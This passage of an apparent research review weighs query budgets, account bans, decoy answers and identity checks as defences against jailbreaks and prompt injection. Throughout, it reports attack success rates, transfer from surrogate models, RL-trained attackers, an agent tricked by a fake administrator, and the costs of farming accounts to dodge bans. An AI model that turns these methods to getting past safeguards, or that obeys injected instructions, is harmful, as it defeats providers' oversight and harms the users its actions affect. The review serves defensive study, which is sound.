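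One search can also supply many attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the method again at Anthropic and obtained 135 attack texts from a single run, so a signature that matched only one of them would miss the other 134. When they added texts from this set to 25 harmful biology questions, 92–100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models answered. The texts reduced the models' accuracy on science benchmarks by less than 5%.

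### Withholding scores and reasons

The simplest way to make replies less informative is to hide token probabilities and reasoning. This also affects honest users, because developers use the probabilities to judge a model's confidence and readers use the reasoning to check answers. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making a model's word choice less random also reduced the information leaked and raised the number of queries an attack needed, though it makes the text less varied.

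Explanations for refusals are harder to give up, because people whose harmless requests are refused need to know whether to rephrase, add context or complain. Without a reason, they may try again several times, using up their budget and perhaps collecting flags.

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for AI agents, where a guard model approves or rejects each action before it happens. In its example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The guard rejects the payment. If it gives no reason, the agent also abandons the legitimate rent increase. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one.

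A better message says that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of any condition they could fake.

Man and colleagues measured how much a guard's explanations help attackers who read every message. Attacks succeeded in 30.3% of cases when the guard gave no specific reason and in 39.3% when it gave reasons under hand-written rules. The researchers then improved the rules by repeatedly testing the guard against an attacker that learned from its messages. With the improved rules, attacks succeeded in 31.1% of cases, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of the users' legitimate tasks while under attack. Careful explanations therefore helped attackers very little in this test. Withholding specific reasons gave only limited protection, partly because the attacker could still see whether each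 action had gone through.

This solution suits prompt injection, where the guard can refer to an honest user's request. In a jailbreak, the person asking for an explanation is the suspected attacker, so the guard has no trusted request to base a safe message on.

### Decoy answers

A provider can also give suspected attackers false feedback. Automated attacks usually use a second model to judge whether each reply is a success, and a standard refusal is easy to recognize as a failure. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) replaced refusals with decoys that look cooperative but contain nothing useful. In *HoneyTrap* (2026), a similar defense, one component gives vague, technical-sounding replies meant to convince the attacker that success is near.

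Decoys work by filling the attacker's list of apparent successes with false ones. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 prompts that would all work on an unprotected model, and the filter misses 5% of them. The attacker gets 50 harmful answers and 950 decoys. If the attacker's judge accepts 97% of the harmful answers and 71% of the decoys, only about 7% of the apparent successes are real. Soosahabi and Namsani estimated those two acceptance rates for one panel of six judges.

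With stricter rules, the panel accepted only 8% of the decoys but missed 18% of the real answers. About 35% of the apparent successes would be real, and an attacker who checked five of them by hand would find at least one real answer 88% of the time. Decoys are therefore far more effective against a fully automated attack than against one in which a person checks a few results.

In one set of experiments, three attack programs each tried 50 harmful requests against two small models. Replacing refusals with decoys cut the verified success rate from 20% to 0–2% for GPTFuzz, from 10% to zero for PAIR, and from 6–16% to zero for AutoDAN-Turbo. GPTFuzz also stopped after about 7 attempts on average instead of 34–38, because it classified decoys as successful attacks.

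Soosahabi and Namsani then warned PAIR's judge about decoys and made it retest each apparent success. PAIR's success rate recovered to 4%, compared with 10% when the defense refused instead of sending decoys. Those rates represent two and five successes, too few to show that decoys still help against an attacker who expects them. Decoys fail when the attacker can check the result directly, for example by seeing whether a payment has arrived.

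In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of decoys varied more between models. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded on all of the HarmBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B without decoys and on 9% with them. Against Qwen2.5-32B, decoys reduced its success rate only from 99% to 64%.

Neither team has measured how decoys affect honest users. Zhao and colleagues' system replaces every safety refusal with a decoy, so someone whose harmless question the model misjudged would get a fabricated answer. They report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it on IFEval, an instruction-following test that gives a model little reason to refuse. Someone asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would be better off with a refusal than with a convincing false answer. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that clear refusals may sometimes be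 necessary. They also found that when they asked a model without safety training to write decoys directly, some of its answers were actually harmful.

### Delayed bans and random filters

An attacker whose account closes immediately after its fortieth query has a good idea which query was responsible, but knows much less if the account closes at the end of the week, after 700 queries. Delay helps only when the flags themselves are hidden, because an immediate refusal reveals which query was flagged. Delay also lets the attacker keep searching until the account closes, and an honest user who loses an account this way can't tell which message caused it. None of the studies above measured how much a delay would slow an attacker.

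Randomness can make the verdict less reliable. Anthropic's preliminary work, which Davies and colleagues report in an appendix, suggests that switching at random between two similar classifiers may improve robustness even when each is vulnerable alone. An attacker would have to repeat queries to find out whether a change had helped. In the example of the reply that is wrong 10% of the time, the attacker needed nine queries in place of one, so noise on that scale makes a search longer but doesn't prevent it. With random switching, a prompt that beats only one of the two classifiers also still gets through half the time, and a harmless question may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

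## Can attackers search elsewhere and arrive with a finished attack?

A provider can count only the queries that reach its own service. An attacker who needs 400 tries to find a working prompt might make 395 of them somewhere else and only the last five on the target. A budget of 100 queries would have stopped the full search, but it doesn't affect those five.

Attackers can practise on a stand-in for the target, which researchers call a surrogate. It might be an older version of the target, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without an account, or the same product used from the attacker's own account. The same product is the closest match, but its provider can count and flag the queries. Malware authors similarly try out files on private testing services, and attackers of image classifiers use surrogates to choose their queries.

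A jailbreaker could put the harmful request to the open model, but a stronger model gives better answers, even when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, by only 7.7% on average.

The method depends on attacks transferring from the surrogate to the target. If they rarely do, the attacker has to do most of the searching on the target, where the budget applies.

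### Why limits on the victim's account miss indirect injection

Like the doctored CV, an indirect prompt injection reaches the model in the victim's own query, so the attacker's search for a working prompt never appears in the victim's account activity. An attacker might try 400 versions of a malicious email on a copy of a company's AI assistant and send the company only the one that worked. A tighter limit on the company's account would inconvenience its employees without stopping the attack.

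The attacker can also send the email to 1,000 companies. If it works on 1% of them, ten companies fall victim on average, although each account has received only one attempt.

If a budget counts each flag against the account where it occurs, it could even do harm, because someone could get a victim's account closed by sending it crude injections that the filter is sure to catch. The provider needs to limit the account the attacker practises on, but there is no such account if the attacker practises outside its service.

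### Universal suffixes

In early tests, attacks developed on one model often worked on others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a program to find suffixes, mostly meaningless strings, that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The program needed access to a model's internal calculations, so the researchers ran it on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. The suffixes then worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of requests to PaLM-2, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude. The rate may have been high on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would make it partly a copy of ChatGPT.

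Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, though they couldn't rule out that OpenAI had patched its models in the meantime. Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco didn't raise the rate of harmful answers on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

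The resistant models had all learned safety from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned only from example answers were much easier to attack, both directly and by transfer.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) provides better evidence on prompt injection, from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

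The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A success therefore took about 200 attempts on average against Opus and 12 against Gemini.

To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. The 2.5% overstates transfer because it includes 44 attacks that originally succeeded against Opus. At least half of those worked again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks (1.7%) transferred to Opus.

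Attacks transferred well from robust models to vulnerable ones and badly in the other direction. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while those that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked only 1–5% of the time on Opus. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attackers can practise on Qwen3 VL without limit, but the resulting attacks are nearly useless against the most robust targets. Attacks found on Opus transfer much better, but finding one takes about 200 attempts on a hosted service that can count and flag them.

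Real attackers would probably see less transfer than this. Participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model to another, so they had in effect developed some attacks on several models. They also saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, and Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their filters.

Some attacks worked across models and tasks with hardly any change. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. An attacker with such a template can reuse it until a defender recognizes it.

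### Practising on a small open model

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested automated attacks in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent handles email, payments, travel and team chat. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, suffixes in the style of Zou and colleagues succeeded in 24% of trials, compared with 45% for TAP, which works only from the target's replies.

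Access to the model's internals seems to have helped little. In a smaller test, random changes to the suffix did about as well as changes guided by the model's internal calculations. The main advantage of using an open model as a surrogate may be that nobody limits the queries.

The researchers then tested suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, in 20 of the combinations. The suffixes succeeded 22–36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes developed on many tasks at once succeeded 7.7% of the time, and those developed on one task succeeded 1.9% of the time. A company that runs its agent on a large Qwen model is therefore exposed to attacks that someone found using a small one on their own computer.

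The transfer test covered only suffixes from a single source model, not TAP's readable attacks. But the readable attacks that worked also differed by target. On Qwen3-4B, a false claim of authority often worked on the first attempt. Such claims mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful attacks made the harmful action look like part of the user's task. An attacker practising on Qwen would usually have stopped before needing this subtler approach.

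### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can prepare a model that writes attacks, rather than a finished text. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, a system that trains a small model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward when an attempt works and becomes more likely to make similar attempts. Nearly all early attempts fail, so a second model judges which of two attempts is more promising, which lets the attacking model learn even from failures. With up to 260 queries for each combination of task and goal, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against GPT-5-nano.

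To test transfer, the researchers used AutoInject and RL-Hammer, an earlier system by Wen and colleagues (2025), to develop attacks on GPT-5-nano, then tried those attacks on other models. AutoInject used up to 260 queries for each attack text, drawn from five source tasks, and RL-Hammer had 3,900 queries for training. One test kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the user's task. The other used eight combinations of task and goal from all parts of AgentDojo.

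| Target | AutoInject, fixed goal | RL-Hammer, fixed goal | AutoInject, eight combinations | RL-Hammer, eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

AutoInject's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.7% in one test and 55.8% in a second, so a single transfer rate for a pair of models can be misleading. The second test had only eight combinations, so four or five easy ones could account for the 55.8%. The targets are also small or fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

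An attacker can try many thousands of attacks during training. In *Heads of Security* (2026), each RL-Hammer-type attacker trained for 1,240 steps with 80 test attacks per step, or 99,200 in all. More training tends to help. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer and a similar system, PISmith, did better against nearly every defense with their full published training budgets than with a smaller one.

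A limit on the victim's account would not count any of this training, but the practice model's provider might notice it if the model is hosted, like GPT-5-nano.

### GPT-Red and the vending machine

OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. GPT-Red practised against a varied group of defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time. It could test drafts on a defender, read the results and revise before submitting a final attack.

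In a test on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without any access to the target and did about as well on average as the human competitors. It did better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Even a budget of one query therefore doesn't stop a capable model that has never practised on the target.

GPT-Red's finished attacks transferred less well between models. In an early training run against nine fixed models, attacks found on one did not always work on the other eight, because the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. GPT-Red can use that skill on a new target, but it still has to test its drafts on something. With the same number of test queries, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, so its training reduced how much searching it needs.

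Attackers can run the remaining tests on a simulation. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which takes orders over the chat program Slack and sets prices. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red tried many messages there and then attacked the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. It got an expensive item's price cut to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and got another customer's order cancelled. A cap on messages to the real machine would not have counted the practice messages.

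Few attackers have a system like GPT-Red. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers who build adaptive attackers keep the code or the trained model private to prevent misuse.

### Old attacks on new models

Attacks from the competition quickly became less effective on newer models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues reported that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Wallace and colleagues found that none worked on GPT-5.6, although the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success.

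Dziemian and colleagues gave each leading company the attacks on its own models, and developers may have trained their models on those attacks. The low figures therefore don't measure how well new models resist attacks that nobody has shared.

Fresh searches can still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm succeeded in about a third of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. But GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the competition's own scenarios, even though OpenAI had left out the defenses that normally surround the model.

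Practice on an older version of the target helped weak attackers most. Kurakin and colleagues gave the swarm a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini and had it attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The list tripled the success rate within 150 queries when Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the attacker, but made almost no difference when Argon was the attacker.

When stored attacks stop working, the attacker has to search for new ones on the target or a very similar system. If the target is a hosted model, this usually requires an account that the provider can limit.

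### Five queries with a stock of attacks

Suppose an attacker arrives with a large stock of finished attacks and can send five queries to the target. Suppose also that each attack works with the same probability t, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − (1 − t)^5, the same formula as for repeated tries at a single target.

Attacks from one source often resemble one another, though, so they tend to work or fail together. In the extreme case, all five share one outcome and the chance of success is t. The middle column below assumes that the five attacks share one outcome half the time and are independent the other half.

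| Transfer rate | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 40% |

A strict query budget helps more when attacks rarely transfer. Suppose the provider had allowed 50 queries instead of five, and that outcomes are independent. At a transfer rate of 1%, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 5% to 39%, so the five-query limit prevents most of the successes. At a transfer rate of 40%, it would rise only from 92% to almost 100%, so the limit prevents very few. If outcomes are fully correlated, the budget makes no difference at any transfer rate, because every later query has the same result as the first.

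Real stocks of attacks are probably somewhere in between. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce attacks with little variety, which would make the outcomes more correlated. Hofer and colleagues' tests of TAP against GPT-5 show how much this can matter. Attacks written for one task and attacks written for many had nearly the same average success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. But over repeated attempts, the single-task attacks broke about 14% of the combinations at least once, while the multi-task attacks broke 30% because their successes were less concentrated.

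Five queries are very few for an attacker who doesn't already have good attacks prepared. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested a simple automated attacker that added random suffixes to prepared templates, with up to five queries for each combination of task and template. The attacker succeeded in none of 50 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 50 against GPT-5.4. Even if the trials were independent, a true success rate of up to about 6% against either model would be consistent with these results.

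An attacker who has practised on the same product has a much better chance of succeeding. In the Gray Swan competition, at least half of the attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model. If each try has a 50% chance of working, at least one of five independent tries would work 97% of the time. A cap of five queries at the point of attack would therefore be almost useless, and the provider would have to stop the attacker's earlier search on their own accounts.

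## What does a ban cost an attacker who can open new accounts?

Closing an attacker's account ends the attack only if the attacker can't get another one. Otherwise the attacker has to pay for a new account and loses any progress tied to the old one. The total loss depends on how many accounts the attacker uses before succeeding.

### Flags before the first success

Suppose each query has a probability s of succeeding without being flagged and a probability d of being flagged. The remaining queries do neither, for example because the model refuses and no filter flags the query. The provider closes the account at the m-th flag.

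Queries that do neither can't decide the outcome, so the calculation can ignore them. Of the others, a share d/(s + d) are flags. The attacker loses the account with nothing to show for it only if the first m are all flags, so the chance of a success before the ban is

1 − (d/(s + d))^m.

Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 queries against a filter that flags half of them. If the provider bans each account at its tenth flag, an account lasts about 20 queries and has about a 2% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs about 50 accounts. The attacker still sends about 1,000 queries in all, the same as without bans, and the only added cost is the accounts.

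| Success per query | Share flagged | Ban at | Chance per account | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 10 flags | 2% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 3 flags | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1% | 50% | 10 flags | 18% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10 flags | 18% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10 flags | 84% | 1.2 |

For a given threshold, only the ratio of s to d matters. An attacker who learns to draw a tenth as many flags gains as much as one who learns to succeed ten times as often. If the filter misses nearly all the failed attempts, as in the last row, the threat of a ban hardly matters.

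### When progress survives the ban

In a longer search, the attacker builds on earlier results. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. An automated attack like this stores its half-finished attempts on the attacker's computer, so it can continue from a new account where the old one stopped. The number of accounts it needs is the total number of flags divided by m.

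If the classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries, ordinary accounts close at ten flags, and new accounts cost $1 each, the search would use up 33,000 accounts. Replacing them would cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 cost of the queries.

None of those three assumptions is a measurement. One half is at least plausible for the flagged share, because Davies and colleagues deliberately tested their attacks on texts that the classifier flagged with some candidate attacks and let through with others. The ban threshold and the price are more uncertain. With half the queries flagged, the accounts would cost:

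| Price per account | Ban at 3 flags | Ban at 10 flags | Ban at 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $11,000 | $3,300 | $330 |
| $1 | $110,000 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| $30 | $3.3 million | $990,000 | $99,000 |

If the classifiers flagged only a tenth of the queries, every figure would be a fifth as large. In the cheapest case shown, the accounts cost no more than the queries.

Bans also take up an attacker's time. At five minutes each, opening 33,000 accounts by hand would take 2,750 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the effect of bans in time. In the paper's main test, people try to get past a model's safeguards without losing their accounts. The developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. To set the penalty, a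 separate team tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts.

The assumed attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, so the actual price of an account matters a great deal. This attacker couldn't afford 33,000 accounts at $1 each but could at 50 cents.

### What accounts cost

Many online services check a new user by sending a code to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a University of Cambridge index that tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely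 trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

At the British price, 33,000 verifications would cost $3,300, and at the Japanese price about $163,000. An attacker can usually choose the country, so high prices in Japan protect a provider only if it refuses phone numbers from cheaper countries.

The advertised price also understates what an attacker pays when verifications fail. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a $0.26 verification works 21% of the time and the vendor gives no refunds, a working one costs about $1.24.

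The index mainly covers social media and shopping sites, and the phone check at an AI company may be easier or harder to pass. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, OpenAI does not generally require a phone check for a ChatGPT account, but does require one before an account can create its first API key, the credential that lets a program send queries. One number can verify up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, so an attacker would need 11,000 numbers for 33,000 accounts. The attacker must also pay for the queries without using the same payment card on every account.

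Older or more trusted accounts cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes one shop that asked between £5 and €300 for Google Ads accounts with a high trust level. Another shop sold TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check, so an identity check doesn't guarantee that the person who passed it is the one using the account.

Some attackers don't open accounts at all. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions a politically motivated hacker who attacked several victims using stolen API keys. Flags on a stolen key count against its owner, who also loses access when the provider closes the account. Other attackers go through resellers, which manage large pools of accounts and sell queries to anyone who pays. A reseller can spread the cost of bans over all its customers, though it might drop a customer who got thousands of accounts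 closed.

### Who has to show identification

Government identification is much harder to obtain in bulk than a phone code. Singh reported that when OpenAI introduced its ID check in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to one verified account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. If every account needed this check, the search above would require the documents of 33,000 people, or convincing forgeries.

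But most users don't face the identity check. OpenAI may require it for certain products, features and models. Anthropic is introducing it gradually "for a few use cases", according to *Identity verification on Claude*, with prompts when people use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks.

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it had to withdraw both models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month, and Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that users worldwide would regain access to that model on 1 July.

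Both companies reserve their strictest checks for people who want fewer refusals when they work on computer security. The same request can come from a burglar or a locksmith, so to speak, and the companies try to find out which. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. In late 2026 the arrangements, as set out by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, were roughly these:

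| Who is asking | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, without special approval | Mainline models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards | Generally available models, with standard safeguards |
| A verified individual | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Defense Access: adjusted safeguards on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
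| An approved organisation | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Red Team Access, for up to 75 users; Specialized Access, for up to 25 |

(Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted organisations, although the program's rules also include it in the level open to individuals.)

Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who want its special access to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules make verified accounts harder to steal or resell, which matters because they are worth much more to an attacker than ordinary accounts.

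So far, identity checks mostly control access to versions with weaker safeguards. An attacker can use an account without Daybreak approval to jailbreak the standard version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and opening a new account may require little more than a phone code. The programs could still help indirectly, because a provider that gives security professionals their own route can set a stricter ban threshold for everyone else without losing as many of those professionals.

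It is too early to tell whether verification reduces misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was a case of copying the model's abilities. But Fable is open to the public, and both model families were available for only part of that period, so the low count is weak evidence about the effect of vetting.

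### The distillation campaigns

The best evidence of how many accounts a well-funded organisation can keep running comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had together generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

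Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. A network of that size could supply the 33,000 accounts in the jailbreak example if it replaced about 13,000 accounts.

However, the distillation accounts lasted much longer than a jailbreaker's would. They averaged about 670 exchanges each, and Moonshot's must have averaged several thousand, since it made 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. In the jailbreak example, an account closes after about 20 queries. The distillation accounts lasted longer because a typical distillation prompt, which might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless by itself, so a content filter has no reason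 to flag it. The campaigns show that companies can get tens of thousands of accounts, but not that they could keep them if every second query set off a filter.

Anthropic did catch them, by connecting the accounts through network addresses, request details, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges in all, about 20 times as many as UK AISI's search needed. If detection takes millions of queries, an attacker may finish long before being caught. A jailbreak search would probably stand out sooner, because so many of its queries get flagged.

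The campaigns continued after February. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million queries from nearly 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*). By September the company was accusing seven China-based labs (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026), and it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). At their peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate at which 660,000 queries would take a little over five hours.

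All these figures come from Anthropic, which uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) sensibly conclude that the number of queries an attacker can make depends on money, the provider's limits and the attacker's ability to get around those limits. A test of a defense that takes the official cap as the attacker's budget will therefore overstate the protection.

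### Honest users who reach the limit

If the provider bans an account at its tenth flag, the account lasts 10/d queries on average, where d is the probability that a query is flagged. An attacker whose queries are flagged half the time gets 20 queries. A security researcher whose legitimate questions are flagged 5% of the time gets 200. An ordinary user with a false-positive rate of 0.5% gets 2,000, which a person who uses a chatbot at work might send within a year.

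Suppose a million ordinary users send 1,000 harmless queries each, flags never expire, and false flags occur at random. About 3% of the users, or 30,000 people, would reach ten flags and lose their accounts. Raising the threshold to 20 would spare nearly all of them, but it would halve the number of accounts an attacker needs, and the researcher would still be banned after only 400 queries.

The provider could ban accounts based on the share of their queries that are flagged instead of the number, which would protect legitimate heavy users. But an attacker can add harmless queries to bring the share down. In the example with 330,000 flags, keeping them to 1% of the total would take 33 million queries. At the twentieth of a cent that UK AISI paid per query, that comes to $16,500, half the price of 33,000 accounts at $1 each.

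Limits on network addresses can affect people uninvolved in the attack, because offices, universities and mobile networks often put many users behind one address. If 200 people in an office shared a cap of 20 queries an hour, each could send one query every ten hours on average. According to the University of Cambridge, the firms that sell phone verifications also route traffic through mobile networks to hide where it comes from. Banning those addresses could cut off ordinary phone customers.

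Identity checks make work harder for some independent security researchers. Neither company lets individuals apply for the access level meant for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a verified individual with Daybreak Blue gets the same refusals as everybody else. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, but it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer. It also warns that its filters may still block legitimate work after approval.

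Other people can't pass the checks because of their documents or where they live. Both companies accept only physical, unexpired government IDs. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form if they all fail. OpenAI doesn't manually override results. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user whose check had failed was told that they couldn't retry but could keep using existing models. In another thread, *Paid ChatGPT Plus user blocked from Codex by mandatory phone verification*, a customer complained that OpenAI's coding tool wouldn't accept their country's phone code and that the company had refused a refund. These two complaints don't show how common such problems are.

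The number of wrongful bans is also unclear. Anthropic offers an appeal form to users who think it has banned them by mistake, but its help article gives no figures for bans, appeals or reversals. Unlike an attacker with spare accounts, a customer with only one account can't keep working while an appeal is pending.

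## What did research on image classifiers find about limiting and linking queries?

Researchers have studied query limits for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, since at least 2018. In that time, attackers have beaten the early defenses and defenders have repaired some of them.

The usual attack produces an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that the classifier labels it differently. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for the picture x if it is within a small distance ε of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f gives the label. For example, someone might alter a nude photo this way to get it past a social network's filter. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

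### Falling query counts

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which small changes to a picture help most, but one who can only send queries has to estimate this by comparing the replies to many slightly different pictures. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues studied attackers who could send a limited number of queries or who saw only the final label. Their method, NES, can start from a picture that already has the label the attacker wants and move it towards the original in small steps while keeping that label.

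Using labels alone, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, needed about 325,000 queries per successful NES attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, reported about 900 for a version of NES that also uses the classifier's score for each label. The two teams attacked different classifiers, but the scores probably explain most of the gap. Without scores, NES by default sends 50 queries to estimate them at a single point.

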